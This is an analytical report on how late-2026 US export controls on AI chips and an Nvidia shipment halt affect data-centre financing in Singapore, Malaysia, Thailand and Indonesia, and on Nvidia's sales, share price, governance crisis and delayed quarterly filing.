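Zankore is not an American company, despite Nvidia's support, so its suppliers would need a country licence to send servers to Indonesia. The Singapore company it borrows through does not remove that requirement, because Singapore is on the same list. Zankore does not appear to have announced how many servers it is waiting for or whether the halt stopped any of them.

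### Indonesia's response and the American offer

By 19 November, Indonesia was reviewing the potential effects of the US curbs on AI chip exports, and analysts had warned of harm to investment and operations (CNA, *US AI chip export curbs*, 2026). On 27 November, the day after news of the halt, the communication and digital affairs minister, Meutya Hafid, said the government had prepared three measures in response to the tighter controls (Antara News, *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls*, 2026).

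On 1 December, Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, said the United States looked forward to working with Singapore, Indonesia and other countries to "securely export" its AI technology. He also said that only trusted partners would keep their access.

Helberg did not promise any licences, which BIS grants. His remarks suggest that the two countries could negotiate easier access, but he did not say what they would have to do in return. For example, Indonesia might have to accept inspections of its data centres or limits on Chinese tenants.

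Limits of that kind would be awkward for Indonesia, which has reasons to keep its relationships with both China and the United States. Before the rule, its coordinating economics minister, Airlangga Hartarto, said the country had room for both Chinese and American AI initiatives. Indonesia was also discussing a $2 billion energy and communications partnership with the United States when Helberg gave his briefing.

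### The three countries compared

| | Singapore | Thailand | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre capacity | More than 1,400 megawatts in 2024; no count of AI chips | 42 data centres in February 2026; no count of AI chips | No reliable total for AI chips; one installation of about 2,300 |
| Planned growth | At least 300 megawatts under the 2024 plan | 750 billion baht of projects, or about 1.59 trillion if TikTok's is separate | Surakarta and Batam projects; proposed sovereign AI fund |
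| Chinese involvement | No separate figure; ByteDance and GDS won permits in 2023 | Probably more than 45 per cent of capacity; TikTok's project is the largest known | No separate figure; INF Tech was the planned user of Indosat's GB200 racks |
| Projects known to be affected | None named | One stalled loan; no named project known to be waiting for servers | Zankore, whose banks are questioning its chip purchases |
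| Government position by early December | Seeks "trusted access", offers to help with US inspections, is reviewing its own monitoring | Expected a limited effect before the halt; wants the criteria and exemptions clarified | Has prepared three measures; the US has offered to work with it on secure exports |

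## The stalled data-centre loans

Zankore's banks want to know whether the Indonesian company can legally receive the chips their loan would buy. Lenders have been asking borrowers across Southeast Asia similar questions since mid-November. Few developers can pay for a large data centre themselves, so banks and investment funds lend them the money and expect customers' payments to cover the debt. Those payments depend on the chips arriving and, for many projects, on a Chinese customer being able to use them.

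### How a data centre repays its lenders

Developers usually borrow through project finance, in which the owners set up a company for one or more sites and that company takes out the loan. 方承業 explains that the lender relies mainly on the project's future revenue, with the equipment as security. The lender often has little or no claim on the owners' other businesses, so it studies the tenant's contract as closely as the borrower's accounts.

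The borrower draws the loan in stages as it reaches milestones, such as finishing the building, connecting the power or taking delivery of servers. Before each draw, it must also meet the conditions in the loan agreement, which normally include obeying the law and holding the necessary permits.

The borrower's business determines what the loan pays for. A landlord such as DayOne borrows for land, buildings, power and cooling, and its tenants usually bring their own servers. Most of DayOne's contracts run for 10 to 15 years, according to *字节撑起近七成生意，数据中心DayOne 赴美上市遇冷？* (郑, 2026), which draws on the company's prospectus.

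An AI cloud provider borrows to buy the chips themselves, and its customers commit for much less time. CoreWeave, an American provider, closed a five-year, $2.6 billion loan of this kind in August 2026. The customer contracts behind the loan average about three years, according to Global Data Center Hub's *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (2026). For roughly the final two years of the loan, the lenders depend on CoreWeave finding new customers for ageing chips.

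A provider in Malaysia now has fewer potential replacement customers, because it would need a data-centre licence to rent a large installation to a Chinese company. Its chips are also worth less as collateral. If a bank seized servers in Johor and sold them to a Malaysian company, the transfer would require a country licence. The bank could avoid this by selling to an American company, but it would have fewer bidders.

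### A finished building with no chips

The numbers in this example are invented. A Malaysian AI cloud provider plans a $1 billion data centre, with $300 million for the building and $700 million for servers. Its owners put in the first $200 million, and banks agree to lend the other $800 million. The first $100 million of the loan pays for the rest of the building, and the provider can draw the remaining $700 million when the servers are ready to ship.

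A customer has agreed to rent all the computing power for five years, which will leave the project $220 million a year after running costs. Repaying $800 million over five years at 8 per cent interest takes about $200 million a year, so the project can pay its debt and have about $20 million a year left.

The builders finish on time, the building passes every test and the customer still wants to move in. But the banks won't release the remaining $700 million, because the server seller has no country licence. If they did, they would have lent $800 million against an empty hall and servers that nobody could lawfully deliver. By refusing, they limit their exposure to $100 million, secured on a building that cost $300 million.

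The borrower is worse off. It has no income, but it owes $8 million a year in interest on what it has already drawn and must pay for the electricity it has reserved. A delay can hurt it even if BIS eventually grants the licence. If the servers start running six months late and the customer's contract still ends on the original date, the borrower has only four and a half years to repay the loan. Repayment would take about $219 million a year, nearly all of the $220 million.

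A landlord that doesn't buy chips could still legally draw its loan without a licence. But its lenders would worry about the rent, since a tenant that can't install servers has little reason to keep paying for the space.

### The four loans in Bloomberg's report

On 25 November Bloomberg reported that banks and funds had slowed or paused financing for projects serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Four loans worth a combined $7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or a shortage of lenders, but nobody had reported a cancellation. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) gives a detailed summary.

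Faisal names three of the borrowers. A $300 million loan for a data centre in Thailand, which other summaries of the report mention, is apparently the fourth, because it brings the total to the right figure:

$6,600 million + $372 million + $480 million + $300 million = $7,752 million.

| Borrower | Amount | Backer | Chinese link | Reported status in late November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | $6.6 billion | Bain Capital | ByteDance uses its Malaysian sites | Some lenders holding off while they make further checks |
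| Digital Halo | $372 million | Partners Group | Alibaba uses its Malaysian site | One bank has declined to join |
| Aolani Cloud | $480 million | None named | ByteDance would use the chips in Malaysia | Several banks reassessing |
| GMI Cloud | $300 million | None named | Tencent would probably use the Thai site | One private credit fund has withdrawn |

Bridge's loan makes up 85 per cent of the total, but much of it may not be new money. In October, Bridge was negotiating to more than double an existing loan to about $6.6 billion, according to 钛媒体's *贝恩资本旗下Bridge Data Centres据悉拟将贷款规模扩大至66亿美元*. The existing loan is probably the one that Campbell's *How JPMorgan, Citi Missed Megaspeed Risks* puts at $2.8 billion and dates to 2025. If so, Bridge is seeking about $3.8 billion more, and the four loans together would provide about $5 billion in new money.

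Two American banks, Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase, added a clause to the draft of Bridge's larger loan. The clause makes the borrower responsible for complying with US export controls and the Entity List. *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the banks could declare a default if Bridge broke the rules. The wording could still change.

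Bridge used to supply data-centre capacity in Malaysia to Megaspeed. In a February memo, it told the lenders that it had replaced Megaspeed with another cloud provider, Zenlayer. It still depends on ByteDance. ByteDance is the main tenant in the first phase of one of Bridge's large Johor data centres, according to EconoTimes' *La Caisse in Advanced Talks for Stake in Bain's Bridge Data Centres* (2026).

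Large loans are usually syndicated, or shared among many lenders. Digital Halo's was described as "fully underwritten", which means that one or more banks promise the whole amount at the start and then look for other lenders to take parts of it. The bank that declined the loan may therefore have left the underwriters with a bigger share than they wanted, without reducing the amount available to Digital Halo. None of the reports says whether the underwriters tried to change their terms.

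Aolani is more exposed because its lenders had apparently not yet committed. The Singapore AI cloud provider had only recently begun inviting banks to join its loan when BIS announced the rule. Bankers froze work on the loan, and those at five lenders discussed pulling out or not joining, according to The Business Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance* (2026). DBS, Singapore's largest bank, is arranging the loan and declined to comment. Aolani said it was working with regulators and lenders to go ahead "in full compliance with the new ruling".

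Speedmatrix agreed to pay $3.2 million for a GB300 rack. At that price, $480 million would buy 150 racks, with a combined computing power about 54 times the threshold for needing a data-centre licence. Aolani is not American either, so its supplier also needs a country licence for Malaysia. The banks are therefore waiting for two licences, unless the chips are for exempt work such as recommending videos.

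The details of the Thai loan come from two brief accounts. The Chinese financial site CFi.CN reported that a fund had withdrawn its support for a $300 million loan for a Thai data centre. The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026) names the borrower as GMI Cloud and says the loan was for Nvidia chips. One fund's withdrawal doesn't mean that GMI Cloud has lost the whole loan, but neither account gives the amount the fund was going to lend.

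### Zankore and two other cases

Bloomberg's total doesn't include Zankore's $3.1 billion loan. The company has signed the loan but not drawn on it, according to *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report from early December. Efforts to bring in more lenders have stalled. Citigroup, ING, Natixis and United Overseas Bank are weighing the chance that BIS will delay, deny or later withdraw a licence.

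Two of Reuters' sources said lenders may lean towards cancelling a signed but undrawn loan if the borrower can't get a licence. Reuters doesn't name a Chinese customer for Zankore, but even a project with only Indonesian customers could have the same trouble getting the country licence.

PaleBlueDot, a Californian AI cloud provider, is seeking about $600 million for a site in South Korea intended for the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu. The project needs no country licence because South Korea isn't one of the five listed countries. Lenders are asking whether it needs a data-centre licence, and PaleBlueDot's American headquarters would not exempt it. $600 million buys far more chips than the threshold allows, so the project would probably need a data-centre licence unless Xiaohongshu used the chips only to recommend posts.

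The Financial Times also reported that lenders had suspended a loan of roughly $500 million for a project linked to ByteDance. This is probably Aolani's $480 million loan, since the amount and customer match, so counting it separately would exaggerate the damage.

### DayOne's share sale

DayOne has put on hold its plan to raise up to $5 billion by selling shares in the United States. It needs outside money to keep growing. In the first half of 2026 it spent $3.11 billion on land, equipment and construction, about six times its revenue, while its operations brought in $14 million in cash. At the end of June it had $4.43 billion of borrowings.

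DayOne paused its US IPO because investors doubted the high valuations of AI infrastructure, according to 钛媒体's *受数据中心及市场担忧影响，DayOne据悉暂缓美国IPO计划*, published on 20 November. The company had not made a final decision and could still sell the shares in 2027. By early December, its connection to Megaspeed had become another obstacle. ChinaTechNews' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026) cites people who said that DayOne must remove every link to Megaspeed before investors will reconsider.

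Losing Megaspeed's unit Speedmatrix should cost DayOne little, because the tenant's 18 megawatts were less than 3 per cent of the 666 megawatts DayOne was billing customers for at the end of June. DayOne told banks it would formally end the relationship within 90 days. DayOne's dependence on ByteDance is a far larger risk, which it can't remove in that time.

DayOne isn't about to run out of money, having raised $4.5 billion from private investors in June. Its agreements with preferred shareholders give it until the end of 2030 to go public. If it misses that deadline, a large enough group of them can require it to begin a formal process for investors to sell their stakes.

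### What lenders now ask for

Lenders may require a borrower to show a US licence before it draws money to buy chips, according to Manoj Purush, a lawyer who runs Reed Smith's Singapore office. He also expects data-centre operators to make demands of their customers, who may have to

- identify who will use the computing power,
- report changes in their ownership or in how they use the chips, and
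- help with licence applications.

These conditions follow from the rule. According to Faisal, BIS presumes that an exporter knows of a prohibited use when a foreign data centre will not or cannot disclose its ownership. A data centre with a secretive tenant could therefore be unable to find a supplier. The law firm Katten told clients that the mix of customers matters more than the location, and advised lenders to write export-control checks into their loan documents.

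The banks have their own legal reasons to be careful, because American law also bans financing controlled items with knowledge of a violation. Asian and European bankers told Bloomberg that American banks face the greater risk. On 18 November, about a dozen of these bankers said their firms had not changed their loan terms. A week later, Standard Chartered, Citigroup and Singapore's largest banks were reviewing their data-centre clients.

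A licence condition protects the lender well at the start, because the bank releases no money until the chips can lawfully arrive. However, BIS might withdraw the licence after the bank has paid for the servers. A default clause is less useful once the servers are running, because a bank that called in the loan over a tenant's violation would be demanding repayment just as the project lost its income. The clause mainly lets the bank force the borrower to replace the tenant.

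The new terms could also make delays worse. A seller must identify the buyer and the site when it applies for a country licence, but the buyer may be reluctant to commit without a loan, and the bank won't lend without the licence. Borrowers could avoid this deadlock if the bank agreed to the full loan but released the money only after BIS approved the shipment. Zankore's loan already resembles this, but its lenders are still uneasy.

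Nvidia has helped some AI laboratories and cloud companies borrow by offering guarantees, promising to support the resale value of chips or committing to rent computing power. Reuters' sources said such help could limit lenders' risks. A guarantee would protect lenders even if the licence were never granted, but it would transfer the loss to Nvidia.

### Who would bear the losses

When nobody has drawn a loan, the losses fall mostly on the data centre's owners. They have usually spent their own money first, and a bank that refuses to release its share loses only fees and future interest. Purush points out that an operator could lose a major customer and still have to pay for reserved power, construction work and interest. The Business Times' *‘Data centre financing may hit the brakes’* (2026) quotes a different view from Olaf Groth, who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley. He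 told Bloomberg that "the headline is about chips, but the bill lands on the lenders", which is mostly wrong for undrawn loans.

Groth's argument is stronger for loans already spent on sites with Chinese tenants, because those sites may lose their rent after 17 February. Even so, analysts quoted in *US chip restrictions could slow AI financing* (Tan Nai Lun, 2026) expect slower growth in lending and lower fees, but no shock to banks' finances. Data centres make up 3 to 5 per cent of loans at Singapore's three big banks, compared with 1 to 2 per cent at similar banks worldwide, according to the research firm CreditSights. The figure is 0.6 per cent at Maybank, Malaysia's largest bank.

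Banks that want to reduce their exposure are finding it harder. Some had struggled to find buyers for parts of their loans. DBS was working on a risk transfer of about $1 billion, a deal in which outside investors agree to absorb some of a bank's losses for a fee. CFi.CN reported that the latest news had slowed the deal.

### The $48 billion and the $49 billion

The press has reported two similar totals for data-centre lending that cover different regions. The $48 billion figure from Natixis, a French bank, covers syndicated loans for data centres in Southeast Asia since 2023. Bloomberg's $49 billion figure covers loans to data-centre companies based in Asia-Pacific over the same period. CFi.CN attributed the $49 billion to Southeast Asia, but The Business Times and El Financiero's *¿Se ‘enfría’ el negocio de la IA?* (2026), which both carried Bloomberg's text, give the region as Asia-Pacific.

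The two counts must use different methods, because otherwise Japan, Australia, India and the rest of Asia-Pacific would have borrowed only $1 billion between them. The data company Dealogic gives a third figure of $36.9 billion raised for data centres in Asia-Pacific from January to 2 December 2026, up 45 per cent from 2025. That implies about $25 billion in 2025, so Dealogic's total for two years is higher than Bloomberg's for nearly four, probably because Dealogic counts kinds of borrowing that Bloomberg leaves out.

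Natixis' total of $48 billion is the most suitable comparison for projects in Southeast Asia. The new money in Bloomberg's four cases and Zankore's loan comes to about $8 billion, equal to a sixth of that total. This gives only a sense of scale, because some of the $8 billion may already be in Natixis' count and other stalled loans may be unreported.

Natixis also says that loans to projects with Chinese owners and tenants came to $3.6 billion, or 7.5 per cent of its total. This seems to understate what the rule puts at risk. Bridge's existing loan would account for most of that sum, and Garcia Herrero, Natixis' chief economist for the region, links 32 per cent of working capacity in four Southeast Asian countries to China. Perhaps Natixis counted only projects with both a Chinese owner and a Chinese tenant, which would exclude Bridge because Bain is American.

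### What slowed lending before the rule

Lenders were growing cautious before November. On 1 September Andrew Ashman, who runs Barclays' syndicated-loan team for Asia-Pacific, said that data-centre borrowing was stretching banks to their limits, according to the Chinese financial site JRJ. He expected lenders to favour borrowers they knew or deals that paid more.

Data-centre companies then had trouble selling shares. On 9 October Firmus, an Australian data-centre company backed by Nvidia, shelved a share sale of about $5 billion. AirTrunk then postponed a $1.5 billion listing in Singapore. By 21 October DayOne was considering delaying its sale or cutting it by about half. Investors were worried about debt, high valuations and the cost of future construction. BIS had not yet published anything, so the rule can't have started DayOne's difficulties, although it gives investors another reason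 not to invest.

The clause in Bridge's loan is also older than the rule. News of Jensen Huang's relationship with Megaspeed's founder broke about a week before BIS acted, and Citigroup and JPMorgan had drafted the clause before then. The American investigation of Megaspeed, Bridge's former customer, is a more likely reason for the clause.

On 13 November, three days before BIS filed the rule, Teoh reported that bankers estimated about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled. They expected delays of up to six months, until Washington made its intentions clear. They already knew that new controls were likely, so American policy had some part in the slowdown. But the Megaspeed scandal was also at its height that week, and one investment banker told Teoh that "the moment the US launches a probe on you, no lender will touch you". The estimate doesn't show how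 much of the slowdown came from fear of an investigation and how much from fear of the coming rule.

Aolani's loan is the clearest case of the rule itself stopping a deal. DBS was still inviting banks to join when the announcement came on 16 November, and bankers had frozen their work by the 18th. By 17 November, other bankers had told Bloomberg they were declining or pausing deals with Chinese customers. They also said falling AI share prices had already made some lenders nervous, so the rule might have done less damage a year earlier.

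Nvidia's halt probably did not contribute to the first four cases, because Bloomberg described them the day before the Financial Times reported the halt. Lenders might have heard about Nvidia's instruction privately, though no report suggests this. The halt could have added to the questions about Zankore that Reuters described in December.

Bankers in Singapore expect loans for AI chips in Southeast Asia to slow for six to twelve months, longer than the Malaysian bankers predicted before the rule. The rating agency S&P doubts that even a reversal would restore confidence quickly, because lenders have now seen how far American policy can reach. Some investors with longer horizons have been less cautious. Two days after BIS announced the rule, the Canadian pension investor La Caisse was still in advanced talks to buy part of Bridge. Bain wanted a valuation of $5 billion for Bridge, while some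 bidders were considering $4 billion.

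## What the halt costs Nvidia

The halt puts an estimated $0.8 billion to $4 billion of Nvidia's sales at risk in the quarter ending 31 January 2027, based on the company's own figures. That is 0.6 to 3.1 per cent of the revenue it expects. Nvidia has more orders than it can fill, so it can often sell the same chips to someone else. It is more likely to receive most of the money late, or from another buyer, than to lose it. A data centre in Johor, however, earns nothing while it waits for servers. Nvidia's shares moved by a much larger percentage in the same weeks, mainly for other reasons.

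### The results and forecast of 17 November

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, up 103 per cent from a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion. Its data-centre business brought in $107.6 billion. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), $60.1 billion of that came from the largest cloud and internet companies. The other $47.5 billion came from smaller AI cloud providers, industrial companies and other businesses. Most Southeast Asian buyers that need a country licence are presumably in the second group, since the largest cloud companies outside China are American.

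Wheatley (2026) reports in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* that Wall Street had expected revenue of $109.1 billion. Part of the revenue above that figure came from China. Betz (2026) reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100 and H200) in China during the quarter and has since stopped. Nvidia had left such sales out of its forecast for the quarter. If analysts did too, these sales explain more than a third of the amount by which revenue beat expectations.

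Nvidia expects revenue of $130.0 billion in the current quarter, plus or minus 3 per cent, while analysts had expected $125.1 billion. The quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13, which inflates the growth from last quarter. Per week, Nvidia expects revenue to rise 4 per cent, from about $8.9 billion to about $9.3 billion.

It is unclear whether Nvidia allowed for the November rule in its forecast. The written forecast, reproduced in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), excludes data-centre computing revenue from China but does not mention Southeast Asia or Brazil. BIS had filed the rule a day earlier, so Nvidia could have lowered its forecast without saying so, or judged the effect too small to mention.

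Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, gave a better indication on 1 December, five days after news of the halt. She told investors that demand still exceeded supply despite the new export controls, and that Nvidia still expected revenue to grow by about 75 per cent in the financial year that starts in February. "Everything is completely still intact," she said, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return* (2026). Her forecast suggests that Nvidia considers a large, lasting loss from Southeast Asia unlikely, but a small shortfall before the end of January is still possible.

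### Why sales by location are a poor guide

Nvidia billed 22 per cent of its revenue to Singapore in the quarter that ended in July 2025. The same share of last quarter's revenue would be about $25 billion, but the halt does not necessarily endanger all of it.

But most of the chips billed to Singapore go elsewhere. Kress told analysts in August 2025 that more than 99 per cent of the data-centre computing revenue billed to Singapore was for customers based in the United States. The November rule exempts US-based customers from the country licence even when their servers go to Singapore.

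Location figures can also miss sales that the rule affects. If a Malaysian cloud provider orders servers from Supermicro, which buys the chips from Nvidia, Nvidia's accounts can show an American sale and nothing for Malaysia. If a manufacturer in Taiwan buys the chips instead, the sale can appear under Taiwan. The invoices overstate Singapore's use and can leave out much of what Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia receive.

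### A range for the sales at risk

A more useful starting point is the $47.5 billion from smaller cloud providers and other businesses. The group made up 41 per cent of Nvidia's revenue last quarter. If it keeps that share, it will bring in about $53 billion this quarter. The rule took effect on 19 November, with about three-quarters of the quarter still to go, so the sales in the affected period come to

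$130.0 billion × (47.5 ÷ 115.8) × 0.75 = $40 billion.

The next step is to assume how much of this would have gone to non-American buyers in the listed countries. The last column of the table shows how next year's 75 per cent growth would change if Nvidia lost all these sales for the whole year and replaced none.

| Assumed share of the $40 billion | Sales at risk by 31 January | Share of the $130 billion forecast | Growth next year if Nvidia lost them all |
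|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | $0.8 billion | 0.6 per cent | 74 per cent |
| 5 per cent | $2.0 billion | 1.5 per cent | 71 per cent |
| 10 per cent | $4.0 billion | 3.1 per cent | 68 per cent |

The percentages are assumptions, but other evidence suggests they are reasonable. Megaspeed was once Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, and according to known records, its Malaysian subsidiary ordered about $2.5 billion of hardware. If the subsidiary ordered that much every year, it would account for about 1.3 per cent of Nvidia's current sales. The low case therefore allows for little more than one customer of that size.

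The high case can be checked against the forecast growth in Chinese rentals. The Institute for Progress expected Chinese companies to rent the equivalent of 1.8 million more H100s abroad by the end of 2027 than in 2026. About two-thirds of their rented computing power is in Southeast Asia, and at that share, 1.2 million of the additional H100s would be there. One GB300 chip is equivalent to 2.5 to 3.8 H100s, depending on the measure. Speedmatrix paid about $44,000 for each GB300 as part of a rack. At that price, the additional chips would cost $14 billion to $21 billion, or roughly $2.3 billion to $5.3 billion a quarter if buyers spread the orders over four to six quarters.

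That is 4 to 10 per cent of what Nvidia expects to sell to the group this quarter. The check leaves out local demand, which lowers the result, but includes other companies' parts in the racks, which raises it.

The calculation also leaves out the largest cloud companies, because the American ones are exempt. If the halt covers them anyway, each 1 per cent of their purchases bound for the four countries adds about $0.5 billion in lost sales. Those sales should return as soon as Nvidia and the server makers separate exempt orders from the rest.

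Even the high case is about as large as the margin of error in Nvidia's revenue forecast, which is plus or minus $3.9 billion. Nvidia could lose every sale in the middle case and still report revenue within its forecast range, so outsiders would have trouble detecting the halt from its results.

### Late, redirected and lost sales

Consider a hypothetical order from a Malaysian provider that would bring Nvidia $100 million. If BIS grants the licence in February and the provider still wants the servers, Nvidia gets the money a quarter late. If Nvidia sends the chips to a buyer in Texas instead, it may get the money in the same quarter. It loses the sale only if the Malaysian provider gives up and nobody else takes the chips.

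Nvidia will probably redirect the halted servers to other customers, because its chips are in short supply. In August, Kress expected supply to remain a bottleneck through at least the next financial year, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Expects 70% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth as Supply Limits Persist* (2026). *英伟达财报电话会* (刘蕊, 2026), a Chinese account of the November earnings call, reports her saying that Nvidia's chips were fully occupied at every large and small cloud company it served. It also reports that some customers were renewing rentals of Hopper chips at up to twice the original price, and that rents for the newer B300 had risen by more than 60 per cent since its launch.

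Nvidia can't always move a chip quickly from one buyer to another. The new buyer needs a finished building with enough electricity and cooling, and may want a different configuration. 刘蕊 reports that Nvidia gives priority to customers whose sites and financing are ready. A buyer in Texas with the money but no electricity connection therefore can't take over the Malaysian order in December.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips in China last quarter, slightly more than the middle case for Southeast Asia. It assumed it would sell none in China this quarter and still forecast higher revenue, because it expected growth elsewhere to more than make up for the loss. Growth elsewhere would probably more than make up for lost sales to Southeast Asia too, while the shortage lasts.

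On 1 December Yicai Global described Nvidia's instruction to its partners as a temporary suspension, though the Financial Times' sources had been less definite. A temporary suspension would be more likely to delay sales than to eliminate them.

When chips are scarce, closing the Southeast Asian market mostly changes who gets them. The halt would cost Nvidia more if supply caught up with demand, because the company would have to find other buyers or write down unsold stock, and every closed market would make buyers harder to find. Nvidia has promised to buy $390 billion of chips, components and manufacturing capacity from its suppliers, up from $279 billion a quarter earlier, according to secwatch.observer. It must pay for much of this even if customers' orders fall.

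Nvidia could also lose money on its guarantees, even if it loses no sales. 刘蕊 puts them at $118 billion in total, including conditional support for some of the newer cloud providers. If any of the guarantees cover providers in Southeast Asia, a long wait for licences could leave Nvidia paying part of their bills.

### Dell and Supermicro

The halt probably hurts server makers before it hurts Nvidia. Nvidia generally records a sale when it delivers chips to a server maker, so it may already have recorded the revenue from chips inside a finished server bound for Johor. Dell or Supermicro has paid for those chips, or owes the money, and can't collect from the Malaysian buyer until the server ships. Nvidia's sales would fall later if server makers with unsold machines ordered fewer chips.

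A stalled order of the same size matters more to Supermicro than to Dell. Supermicro had revenue of about $22 billion in its financial year to June 2025, while Dell had about $96 billion in the year to January 2025. At the price Speedmatrix agreed to pay, an order for 100 GB300 racks is worth $320 million, or about 1.5 per cent of Supermicro's revenue that year and 0.3 per cent of Dell's. Both companies' AI sales have changed since then.

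When a server order is cancelled, Nvidia loses more profit than the server maker does. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after production costs, while Supermicro kept about 11 cents in its 2025 financial year. The server maker's main problem is therefore the cash tied up in machines it can't deliver, which it can recover by selling them to an American buyer if they suit the buyer's site.

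### Huang's resignation and return

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, resigned as chief executive on 12 November. The board's chair, Harvey Jones, said Jensen Huang had disclosed personal conduct that did not meet the company's code and standards. Wheatley reports that he had admitted days earlier to a relationship with a businesswoman. She is Alice Huang, the founder of Nvidia's former customer Megaspeed, which raised the question of a conflict of interest.

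Kress took over as interim chief executive. On 17 November Jones told analysts that the board did not intend to bring Huang back and had hired a firm to find a successor. That morning Nvidia had announced a committee of independent directors, outside advisers and lawyers to oversee national security and export controls.

Six days later the board announced that it had voted unanimously to reinstate him. Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026) reports that the directors said they were satisfied with his candour and that information from senior US officials had left them confident his return posed no national security risk. President Trump called it "the correct and proper decision". The board's independent investigation continued.

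The reversal gave investors reason to doubt the board's judgement, whatever they thought of Huang. Nvidia's directors had publicly ruled out his return and then approved it within a week, before their own investigation was finished. On 26 November the credit-rating agency S&P put Nvidia's rating on watch over governance, which means it might soon change the rating.

A watch of this kind is a warning about how directors and executives run the company. The company earned $65.3 billion in three months, so it is in no obvious danger of missing its debt payments, and a few billion dollars of delayed servers would not change that. S&P's reason is enough to explain the watch without the halt, although the watch and the halt became public on the same day.

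### The shares from 16 November to 4 December

News of the halt broke on Thanksgiving Day, when US stock markets were closed. Investors in New York could first react to both the halt and S&P's announcement in a shortened session on Friday 27 November. Even an exact share price for that day would not show how much of any change was due to the halt.

| Date | What happened | Nvidia's shares |
|---|---|---|
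| 16 November | BIS filed the rule | Already sliding after Huang's resignation |
| 17 November | Nvidia published its results after the market closed | Down about 17 per cent for the year at the close, then up about 4 per cent in late trading |
| 18 to 20 November | The rule took effect on the 19th | One account puts the fall after the results at about 13 per cent |
| 23 November | Nvidia announced Huang's return | Rose sharply |
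| 26 November | News of the halt; S&P's rating watch | US markets closed |
| 27 November | First US trading after both announcements | A shortened session |
| 1 December | Kress repeated the growth forecast | Up about 5 per cent before the market opened |
| 4 December | Nvidia said its quarterly report would be late | Down 7.81 per cent |

Investors bid up Nvidia's shares late on 17 November when they saw its results, even though they already knew from the published rule that its customers in five countries would need licences. The figures for that day come from The Straits Times' *Nvidia delivers strong results as investors weigh post-Huang future* (2026). The rule may have contributed to the earlier slide, but the leadership crisis started that slide four days before BIS filed the rule.

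The figure of 13 per cent for the fall comes from AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026), a machine-written summary. If the figure is right, the rule taking effect is one possible cause. Others are that Nvidia had just said it had stopped selling to China and that it had no permanent chief executive.

Reports of the rise on 23 November need similar care. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO 11 Days After Resignation* (2026) reports only that the shares "rose sharply". Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Board Brings Jensen Huang Back As CEO In Dramatic Reversal*, reports a 29 per cent surge, in an article time-stamped 9.51 that morning. If that is New York time, the market had been open for 21 minutes, so the figure can't be the change for the day. A rise of that size would have added about $1 trillion to the company's value, which is hard to accept on the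 evidence of one article. Still, the shares clearly rose, and investors evidently cared a great deal about who ran the company.

Nvidia's shares rose 5 per cent before the market opened on 1 December, after the halt had become public. An EconoTimes headline linked the rise to a release of 15 articles on AI and computing, which seems a weak explanation for so large a move. Intel's shares were up 3 per cent at the same time, so investors may have been buying chip companies in general.

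In the middle case, the halt would have too small an effect to see in Nvidia's share price, which moves by several per cent a day. The $2 billion of lost sales would cost Nvidia about $1.4 billion in gross profit, or 0.04 per cent of its value of about $3.7 trillion. That value is based on a share price near $155 on 17 November, down 17 per cent from about $186 at the end of 2025, and on the roughly 24.2 billion shares implied by the company's earnings per share.

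A permanent loss would matter more. The middle case amounts to about 2 per cent of Nvidia's revenue over a full year. If investors thought profits would stay 2 per cent lower for good, they might value the company at about $75 billion less. Nvidia's shares rose or fell by a larger percentage than that on several days in this period, so the share price can't show whether investors expect the halt to last.

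AI shares also fell generally in November and early December, so Nvidia would probably have lost value even without a scandal or a new export rule. Comparing Nvidia with a general index of chip companies only partly corrects for this, because Nvidia is so large that its own fall pulls the index down. A comparison with chip companies that sell little to Southeast Asia would be better, but it still wouldn't separate the effect of the halt from that of Nvidia's leadership troubles.

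### The late quarterly report

Nvidia had until 4 December to file its 10-Q, the detailed quarterly report that American companies must submit to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock-market regulator. Three days earlier, Kress had said the company was "well into completing" the report and still expected to file on time. On 4 December, Nvidia instead filed a notice that the report would be late. Nvidia had last missed a quarterly deadline in September 2006, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026).

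Nvidia said in the notice that it had a material weakness in its internal controls, meaning there is a reasonable possibility that its checks would fail to catch a significant error in its accounts in time. It said senior management had failed to set an appropriate tone and had not reported their relationships as company policy requires. It did not blame a particular accounting mistake.

Investors should also no longer rely on Nvidia's earlier assessments of its controls or on the related opinion from its auditor, PwC, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Delays 10-Q Filing After Disclosing Material Control Weaknesses* (2026). An auditor's opinion on controls is separate from its opinion on the accounts, so the weakness does not show that the $115.8 billion of revenue is wrong. But figures from the November results, including those used for the Southeast Asia range, could still change in the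 final report.

The inquiry covers Huang and a former executive. Nvidia said it was still investigating whether his relationship with Alice Huang had broken US laws or company policies (CBS News, *Nvidia delays SEC quarterly report as it investigates "material weaknesses"*, 2026). Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, and Nvidia gave his testimony as one reason for delaying its quarterly report (Combs, *Nvidia misses SEC filing deadline*, 2026).

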